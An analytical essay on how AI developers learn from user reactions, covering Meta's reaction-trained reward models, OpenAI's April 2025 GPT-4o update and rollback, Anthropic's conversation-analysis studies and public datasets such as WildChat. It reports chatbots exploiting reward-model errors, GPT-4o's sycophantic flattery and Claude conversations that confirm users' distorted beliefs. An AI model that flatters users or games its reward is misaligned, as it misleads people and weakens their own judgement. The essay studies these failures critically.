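
In one of the cleaner experiments, Meta trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Recent judgements also mattered, since Meta's reward models soon did little better than chance at predicting preferences from new live chats.

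Version 12 is the most informative result for anyone without access to a product. It had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones, where the reward model more often gave higher scores to replies from the version that Version 12 was meant to replace. Meta had collected the internal conversations by asking data vendors, user researchers and content specialists to chat with the model. This setup was close to a controlled study, and it showed a possible problem that the data from real use did not.

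Two details complicate the comparison. Nie and colleagues describe the split inconsistently, in one place as two reward models trained on different traffic and in another as win rates on different traffic. Raters also appear to have supplied the preferences in both cases, so the comparison is about whose conversations they judged, rather than how users' behavior differs from raters' opinions.

After the failure, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%, because a higher rate suggests that training has exploited the reward model's errors. The rule doesn't fit the data very well, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user conversations and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%.

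The internal win rate is a better predictor. All five versions that scored above 57% on it made a significant gain in breadth, and none of the three that scored around 50% or lower did. This pattern was found after the fact in only eight cases, so it may be luck. If it isn't, people recruited to chat with a model can help predict how the public will respond. Meta could check this on its next eight versions.

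### Why a reaction can mislead a reward model

Nie and colleagues concluded that reaction signals were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Their four reasons all concern what a reward model learns when trained to predict reactions.

Users often give feedback late. When a model asks a clarifying question, they tend to give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, not to the question. The reward model then learns to score long answers above questions, even when the answer was good only because the model asked the question first.

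Reactions also cluster at the end of a conversation, among phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night". A reward model credits these pleasantries because it cannot detect that the user was pleased with the conversation before them. The same problem led Meta's other chatbot to say "bye". Nie and colleagues also connect it to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down reactions depends on the kind of conversation. It is very different in romantic role-play and image generation, for example. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation, without measuring the quality of the reply.

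The user's earlier mood has a similar effect. Someone who has been enjoying a chat is likely to approve of whatever comes next, and the reward models gave too much weight to the sentiment of previous turns.

If the reward model had learned only to detect differences in mood and kind of conversation, it would do limited damage. During training it scores several replies to the same message, so a model that only detected role-play would score them all alike, and the chatbot would learn nothing from the scores. But if a reply can itself make a chat look happier or more romantic, the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model by writing such replies.

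Han and colleagues' heart model may well have the same weaknesses. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it ranks the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time, but some of that accuracy could come from recognising emotional conversations, where hearts are common. The team tested whether a model can learn to compare replies from reactions to single replies. They took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, kept one reply from each pair at random, and found that accuracy fell by only 3%. But in that dataset about half the labels are positive whatever the subject, and someone judged every pair. The test shows that a model can learn from unpaired judgements, but it does not measure the biases that arise when users choose whether and when to react.

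Correcting the reward model may not be enough. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns.

Meta ultimately used reaction signals only to help rank possible training examples. Nie and colleagues cite the failure of version 12 as a further reason for this caution. That argument is weaker than the four biases because the reward models involved in the failure seem to have learned from raters rather than from user reactions, which makes it a reason to be careful with any reward model.

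### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is different because the live experiment itself produced the wrong result. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update. OpenAI used intelligence and safety tests to narrow these to a handful, then A/B tested them on some of its users. The winner was a version employees called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

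The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the thumbs signal. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before a release, OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to the model. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but outsiders can't tell without the internal records.

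OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and its blocking safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the whole process produced on the order of hundreds of signals. To stop the launch, managers would have had to trust a few colleagues' unease over almost all the other evidence. They relied on the metrics and launched, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

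OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, after user complaints and two days of monitoring, it had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick fix and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI's A/B test measured approval and return visits, and flattery can raise both. Adding more users would have reduced random error, which is the problem with small university studies, but it would also have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The test needed different measurements, such as whether the model agreed with false claims or how people felt about its advice a month later.

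Averages can also hide harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users per arm, that would be about 70 people in each arm, too few to noticeably change the average however the model affected them.

The complaints that did alert OpenAI were also unrepresentative. They came from vocal users, some of whom were testing the model with deliberately silly ideas (one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told it had potential). These users may have been a minority, but they were right about the model, and their screenshots showed what its replies were like, which an average approval rate doesn't.

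### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account three days later, it said it would also add sycophancy tests to its release process and that problems of behaviour or personality could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

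The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which had useful gains in maths, science and coding. That version was also sycophantic, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged when he complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. Anyone who uses April 2025 as a before-and-after comparison is therefore comparing a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one.

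Later reporting suggests that thumbs ratings were a small part of the user feedback involved. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization" internally, according to another Journal article, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. According to the same article, early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

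If these accounts are right, OpenAI had much better data than hearts or thumbs and still got a sycophantic model. When a user chooses between two answers to the same message, the kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for both, so they don't bias the choice as they did in Meta's data. The most likely reason for the sycophancy is that many people prefer the flattering answer when they see the two side by side, and cleaner data would only teach a model that preference more accurately.

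The commercial pressure continued. A December 2025 Journal report, carried by Mint Mumbai, quotes someone who worked on the earlier model and called its effect on the number of daily users a "'wow' bump". GPT-5 was less likely to validate whatever users told it, and outside specialists who compared the two models judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relayed the Journal's report of a memo in which Altman asked for "better use of user signals".

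None of this proves that OpenAI returned to its old methods. A company can use the same signals with better safeguards, and Altman reportedly believed that the worst effects were under control. OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day by then, and that some of them protested that its successor was colder. Their attachment is evidence of what they liked, but a daily count of users can't show whether the model had been good for them.

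### What readers have to take on trust

All three programmes measured approval or engagement, and none of the published accounts includes a measure of whether users were better off. Meta's A/B tests of its characters lasted a week, which is too short to show a habit forming. Han and colleagues mention long-term satisfaction as a future target but warn that signals like retention are much harder to predict from a single reply.

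The companies also withhold the underlying data. Meta published percentage changes in engagement without the starting levels, so a 19% rise in depth could mean one extra message a week or fifty. It released neither the conversations nor the reward models. OpenAI gave no figures for its A/B tests. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold conversations, but it doesn't explain why a graph with ten points has no numbers on its axes.

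As a result, readers can't resolve the inconsistencies they find. Nie and colleagues write that unnecessary refusals on user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, but their appendix shows a drop from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. They also describe a sharp increase in emojis around versions 11 and 12 as part of what went wrong, while the appendix shows fewer replies with emojis in those versions than in version 10. The text and the appendix may draw on different sets of prompts, which someone with the data could check in an afternoon.

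No outsider can rerun these experiments, because that would take the old model versions, a product to put them in, and users who haven't agreed to take part in a study. Han and colleagues at Meta didn't ask users for that agreement. They state that an internal board reviewed their work and that they analysed de-identified interactions under the product's terms of service. A university ethics committee might well want more than that before letting a researcher test a chatbot trained to get heart reactions on users across a million messages.

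## Studies of company conversation logs

A company can also study people's reactions without running an experiment, by analysing conversations its users have already had. These observational studies can show how often something happens and what tends to happen alongside it, but they seldom show what caused it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has published several studies by its own staff, and in 2026 it let three outside groups design their own.

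### How Anthropic Insights turns conversations into counts

The outside groups used the same tool as the staff, Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain why even the company that holds the logs has trouble studying them. Reading the logs puts users' privacy at risk and may distress reviewers, and no team could read millions of messages a day, so the researchers had Claude read them.

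An analyst takes a random sample of conversations and writes a fixed set of questions about each one. The questions can be multiple-choice, numeric, or open-ended, such as "what task is the user working on?" Claude answers every question for every conversation, under instructions to leave out private details.

Multiple-choice answers only need counting, but open-ended ones need grouping first. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into $k$ groups in a way that makes this sum small:

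$$\sum_i \lVert z_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of numbers for conversation $i$, $c(i)$ is the group that contains the conversation, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of the lists in that group. Each list should be close to its group's average.

The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude writes a title and a description for each remaining group, and then a check removes descriptions that contain private information. The analyst gets the descriptions, counts and cross-tabulations of the questions, but never the conversations. In 2024, a run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

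For safety investigations, Anthropic's staff use a version of the tool that has no minimum group sizes and lets them trace results back to accounts. Outside researchers don't have access to this version. Tamkin and colleagues describe how staff used it to find a network of automated accounts that was producing search-engine keywords with Claude, although no single conversation broke the rules.

### Where the counts go wrong

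Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 made-up chats whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. But Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which includes guidance for outside researchers, warns that the original tests didn't cover questions about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which a study of reactions depends on.

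One common error comes from requiring Claude to make a judgement about every conversation, which it will do whether or not the conversation supports one. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might record someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary hobby. A question about what Claude did wrong will likewise produce a fault for every conversation unless "nothing notable" is a possible answer.

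The tool also overstates harms. The instructions for writing group descriptions favour clear accounts of harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, even if none exists. It can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". This bias is reasonable for a safety team, which would rather check a false alarm than miss an attack, but it makes the descriptions a poor measure of how common a harm is.

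Group sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends using multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is and open-ended groups to find out what it looks like.

Multiple-choice counts have errors of their own, which matter most for rare events. Let $\pi$ be the true share of conversations with some feature, $s$ the share of those that Claude flags, and $f$ the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake. The tool then reports

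$$\pi_{\text{reported}} = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

Suppose the tool flags 90% of true cases ($s$) and wrongly flags 10% of other conversations ($f$). If half of all conversations contain a misunderstanding, it flags 50%, the correct share, because the missed cases and false alarms cancel out. If one conversation in a thousand contains a delusion, it flags about 10%, roughly 100 times the true rate.

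### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied rare events in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors worked elsewhere. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

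A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which it divided into three kinds. Reality distortion potential arises when, for example, Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let Claude make moral judgements for them. Action distortion potential arises when they let Claude make decisions that ought to reflect their own values, such as what to write to a partner. The study called disempowerment "actualised" only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

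A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe on every measure.

| Measure | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
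| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |

The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer than reality distortion, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

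The accuracy of the severe rates is uncertain. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level unless the human had answered "severe". If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about 750 of the 1,140 cases of reality distortion. The study also missed cases, because the screening lost more than a tenth of the relevant conversations and few people return to a chat to report that they regret its advice. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

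Their measure of authority projection misclassified some conversations. It was meant to capture users who treated Claude as their superior, but the second most common pattern in the severe examples was users making Claude behave as their servant.

To find out whether users liked these exchanges, the team applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across subjects. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, perhaps because those signs often included regret.

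This result comes from real users, so it supports the worry about training on reactions better than experiments with simulated users can. It is still a correlation, though. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. As in Meta's data, users' moods and their choice of whether to rate could also have affected the figures. The thumbs-up rates appear only in a chart, so readers can't easily tell how large the differences are.

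A further test suggests that training doesn't directly reproduce users' preference for disempowering answers. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. Compared with picking at random, this didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model apparently lacked the strong preference that users showed in their ratings, but it didn't discourage such answers either.

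In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have caused some of the increase. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or people who used to complain about basic errors may have stopped rating as those errors became rarer, which would raise the share of personal conversations among those rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart without random assignment.

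### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three outside groups on what it believes were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Each group wrote its own research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the tool could use. The groups then tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and revised them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on samples from April and May 2026. Its staff read every open-ended group description and withheld some before handing over the results. The outside groups then had about 60 days to produce a first write-up.

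| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with Claude | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 conversations in Claude Code, a programming tool |
| Open-ended groups redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

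The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the research only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic says it asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of the tool's methods. It had no say over the findings, and the groups could publish results that were inconvenient for it.

Anthropic says it shared most of what the tool found about misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. The Stanford group gives a different account in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which says that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies. The difference hardly matters for common behaviour. If 4.28% of conversations were missing and half of the rest showed some behaviour, the rate for the full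 sample would be between about 48% and 52%. But the missing conversations could contain nearly all cases of a rare kind of misuse.

Anthropic's percentages for Oxford omit all results for one question because Anthropic strongly suspected that the question's wording had led the tool to produce misleading descriptions. This is plausible given how the tool handles badly phrased questions, and including the results might well have misled people. But outsiders can't check the decision without the conversations or the discarded results.

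The outside groups rehearsed their questions on WildChat to catch such problems, since it let them compare Claude's answers with the actual text. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. However, WildChat's conversations are more casual and creative than those on Claude.ai, and some questions that worked well in the rehearsal produced misleading categories on the real data.

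In preparation, the Stanford group (Shao and colleagues) tested each question on only ten WildChat conversations, which they labelled by hand and compared with a Claude model's labels. At first the labels matched 56% of the time, and the group reworded the questions until the labels matched on all ten. This is weak evidence that Claude would label other conversations accurately. If it answered a question correctly 74% of the time, it would still get all ten right about once in every 20 attempts on fresh conversations. A perfect score is more likely on conversations already used to improve the wording, as these were.

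The group also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the answers didn't all fall into one category. Its measure was normalised entropy,

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of categories and $p_k$ is the share of conversations in category $k$. The result is 0 if every conversation lands in the same category and 1 if they spread out evenly. Several of the main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so they did sort conversations into different categories. But this says nothing about whether they sorted them correctly, since random answers would score close to 1.

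### The privacy test

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to a team at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify users. The team identified no one, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because its description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since it exposes no person or small organisation, but plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

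An unsuccessful attack is some evidence that the tool protects privacy, but it isn't proof. Tamkin and colleagues say that the tool's written descriptions make formal privacy guarantees difficult, so Anthropic relies on several imperfect safeguards and on tests like this one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by other researchers on extracting private information from this kind of output, describes the same safeguards and gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

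With that minimum, the pilot's samples were already too small to show some of the behaviour in the disempowerment study. Something that happens in one conversation in 10,000 would occur about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, too few to form its own group. Severe reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, would occur about 190 times. Raising the minimum to 200 would hide severe reality distortion too, unless Anthropic also provided larger samples.

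### What the three groups found

By August 2026, Stanford had a full paper, while Oxford and METR were still writing theirs. The early results from Oxford and METR come from Anthropic's summary of the pilot.

Oxford's study is the most directly about users' reactions. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They tended to engage more intellectually when it behaved eccentrically, and to seem satisfied when it was simply helpful. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

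People could be expected to push back when Claude refuses, so that result is modest evidence that the ratings measure something real. The link between Claude's warmth and users' positivity is harder to interpret. Warmth may please people, but cheerful people may also bring out a warmer tone in Claude. Claude also rated both sides from the same transcript, so its impression of one could affect its rating of the other. These results rely on questions about users' emotions, and nobody had validated the tool on such questions.

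METR found that newer Claude models appeared to save programmers considerably more time than older ones. Its method compares how long a task took with Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. METR found that these estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. That correlation is necessary, but it doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate. If Claude estimated twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and the calculated savings would be far too high.

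METR's earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), had similar problems. It used transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and checked Claude's estimates against only 34 known times. METR warned that transcripts leave out tasks people do without AI, so the estimates probably overstate the overall benefit. The pilot offered METR a far larger sample, but coding transcripts still don't record work done elsewhere.

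Stanford's paper has the most detail. Shao and colleagues sorted tasks by how serious and how reversible a mistake would be, and found that 56% were "consequential" or "high-stakes". Anthropic's summary says this applied to over half of Claude conversations, but the 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that involved no clear task, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Using a separate question, the study found high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations. This supports the lower figure, because 7.8% is what one would expect if the study's 12% for such tasks applied to only two-thirds of the sample.

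The paper's figure for teaching has the same problem. The paper reports that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations, but this excludes the roughly 30% in which nobody was trying to learn anything. Claude actively taught the user in about 47% of all conversations.

Users most often responded to Claude's answers by reworking them substantially. The share who used them unchanged fell from 21% for the least serious tasks to 13% for the most serious. Reworking was most common for consequential tasks, at 60%, and dropped to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more users asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that this shift could mean weaker oversight where it matters most. But asking for an explanation could also be sensible, for example when someone needs to understand a contract before signing it.

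About half of the conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, such as a vague request, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding. Claude attributed the friction to the user in 19.4% of cases, to the model in 38.6%, and to a combination of problems in 42%. Users took an active step to fix the problem 78.7% of the time.

| What the user did | Share with a productive outcome |
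|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asked clarifying questions, or otherwise checked for a misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| Repaired the misunderstanding directly | 61.8% |

These are useful descriptions of how people react when something goes wrong, which product ratings don't provide. They don't show that challenging Claude works better than the alternatives, because people may challenge its reasoning mainly when they know the subject and would probably have done well anyway. A "productive" outcome is also only Claude's classification, made afterwards from signs of clarification, refinement or learning in the transcript. The count of restarts covers only those within the same conversation, so it excludes users who gave up and started a new chat.

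Shao and colleagues also compared 19 countries. Users asked Claude to explain things more often in countries whose governments scored higher on a published index of AI readiness, with a correlation of 0.54. Because there were so few countries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.8. Claude taught at similar rates everywhere, so the difference seems to come from how people use it, though language, occupation and subscription prices could all be involved.

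### What the pilot could not supply

None of the outside researchers read a Claude user's conversation. They could count how often users pushed back, but they couldn't see what Claude had written just before. Shao and colleagues name this as a limitation and say they also couldn't check Claude's labels against the real conversations.

The researchers also couldn't follow anyone over time, because each study used a single random sample and treated every conversation separately. Company staff can, and for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI tracked around 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for three months. Outsiders have occasionally seen long records of one person's use, but not through research programmes. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, and the court filings quoted from months of his conversations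 with ChatGPT. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, argues that research shouldn't have to depend on lawsuits.

The pilot had no random assignment either. Stanford's data included the model version for each conversation, which allows comparisons between versions, but different kinds of people may have used each version. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare use before and after. That comparison has some value, but early users of a new model aren't a random group and may save their hardest tasks for it.

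Transcripts contain little about what happens after a conversation ends. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that users may edit Claude's output later. Even so, they advise people to engage actively with AI partly because doing so "correlates with better outcomes on consequential work and greater learning gains". The study didn't measure learning or the quality of users' work, so its own data can't establish either claim.

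All three studies drew only on users of Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans, which excluded business customers and people who reach Claude through other companies' software. Stanford's conclusions about work therefore describe people who use a personal account for it. Its sample also left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer tasks that Claude carries out with less supervision. METR's sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

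Shao and colleagues don't list thumbs ratings among their data, so they had to infer reactions from what users typed. Users rarely stated opinions explicitly, and only 6.8% of conversations contained enough for Claude to rate the user's attitude towards AI and work. Anthropic's researchers had half a million rated interactions for the disempowerment study. An outside group would need similar data to check the study's finding that users preferred the more worrying conversations.

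### Research by permission

The Center for Humane Technology objects to such partnerships because they are one-off arrangements that go to people with contacts inside the company. It also argues that researchers have to trust that the company's data are accurate and complete, even if they suspect the company would rather not share signs of serious problems, and that they may hesitate to publish unflattering results when their work depends on the company's goodwill. The Center would prefer a shared system for querying several companies' data.

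Anthropic's contracts address part of this objection by preventing it from vetoing findings. Anthropic also published the same group descriptions and counts that the researchers received, so others can reanalyse them. This is already useful, because readers of the Stanford paper can see that "over half of Claude conversations" should be about 37%. METR's work provides another possible check, since Anthropic reports that its own staff have studied similar questions using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. METR is free to say if it disagrees with them, though Anthropic put the two teams in touch during the research, which makes them less independent.

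Anthropic chose groups it already had a relationship with, reasoning that they would cope with the problems of a pilot. It paid for the analysis, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which data to share. Anthropic found the programme slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't yet decided whether to expand it. Groups that hope for another study therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever their contracts allow them to publish.

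The published data also don't show whether Claude read the conversations correctly. Imperial College tested whether the results exposed users but didn't test their accuracy. An equivalent test of accuracy would require someone outside Anthropic to read a sample of real conversations, perhaps from users who had agreed to it, and compare them with Claude's answers. For a common category such as friction, 400 conversations would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often Claude and a human reader agree. Rare harms would require many more, chosen from both the conversations Claude had flagged and those it hadn't.

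## Data outsiders gather without the company

Researchers who want to read real conversations, not just a company's counts of them, have to get them from other sources. They can run their own chat service, collect votes from visitors to a website, ask users for their chat histories, or read what a court has ordered released.

### Free chat services

For *WildChat*, the largest public collection, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their transcripts. The original release has about a million conversations, each with timestamps, the user's country and state, and a hashed IP address (a scrambled code for the user's internet connection). A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

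WildChat records reactions only if users typed them. *WildFeedback* (2024) tested whether a GPT model could detect satisfaction and dissatisfaction in such text. The model agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfaction that humans had marked. Its error rates imply that humans and the model each found satisfaction in about 16% of the test cases, but humans found dissatisfaction in about 30% and the model in about 17%. The model's counts would therefore make pleased and displeased users seem about equally common.

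WildChat's users are unusual too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat conversations up to September 2024 with those of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

| Subject of conversation | Copilot, users active 1–10 days | Copilot, users active 26 days or more | WildChat, users active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
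| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's casual users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its casual users. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use of AI. They are probably right, but Copilot isn't a neutral standard either. It was attached to a search engine, and 62% of its tasks in the first days of the study were simple factual lookups.

The free service also attracted people with specific purposes. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the way WildChat collects data might encourage people to use it for sensitive or disallowed tasks. Other people seem to have used it for bulk jobs such as translation, sending large numbers of prompts from identical templates. Hicke and Tomlinson ended their sample at September 2024 to avoid most of this traffic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026)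 started with the 3.2 million conversations in the standard release, which leaves out 1.54 million toxic ones. About a million remained after duplicates, conversations from the older release and non-English conversations were removed. A filter for frequently repeated phrases then removed three-quarters of those.

WildChat is weakest for tracking the same person over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 95% of WildChat's "users" have a single conversation, but a user here is only a hashed IP address. Someone who switches from home to office counts as two users, and people who share a network can count as one.

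In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks over six months, and people wrote more complex messages. Most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the start, while individual users hardly changed their habits. Without reliable user records, a researcher could easily have concluded that people were learning to use the chatbot.

WildChat's conversations also become outdated. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 of them to study how AI systems fail, and all of them date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the service mostly ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Anthropic's outside partners also used WildChat to prepare for working with Claude's data, though it was an imperfect substitute. It is still the best place for an outsider to read many real requests, as long as nobody assumes its percentages apply to the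 general public.

Meta had made a similar trade in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. The terms allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a release of 353,000 conversations with more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Users could give a message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. They gave a thumbs-up to roughly 2% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to roughly 2%, each about twenty times the rate at which users of Meta's later chatbot gave hearts.

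Xu and colleagues then had crowdworkers judge a sample of the same messages, with three judging each one. The crowdworkers rated 90% of liked messages as good, but also 82.5% of messages with no reaction. They rated about 49% of disliked messages as good, when each reason for a dislike is weighted by how often users gave it.

Trolling doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers about BlenderBot 3's messages. About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to trick the bot, but the disagreement was nearly as large in ordinary conversations. Some users may have been careless, and others may have known something about their own question that a crowdworker couldn't see. The feedback was still useful for training. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the retrained model's replies as good, up from 85.3%. BlenderBot 3 is long obsolete, but the data is still valuable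 because outsiders rarely get both users' ratings and raters' judgements of the same messages.

### Votes on anonymous answers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers use the same method for raters' comparisons.

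Because each visitor compares two answers to the same prompt, the visitor's mood can't favour either model. Visitors also choose their own questions. But many come to test chatbots, and their votes record first impressions, formed before they have run the code or followed the advice.

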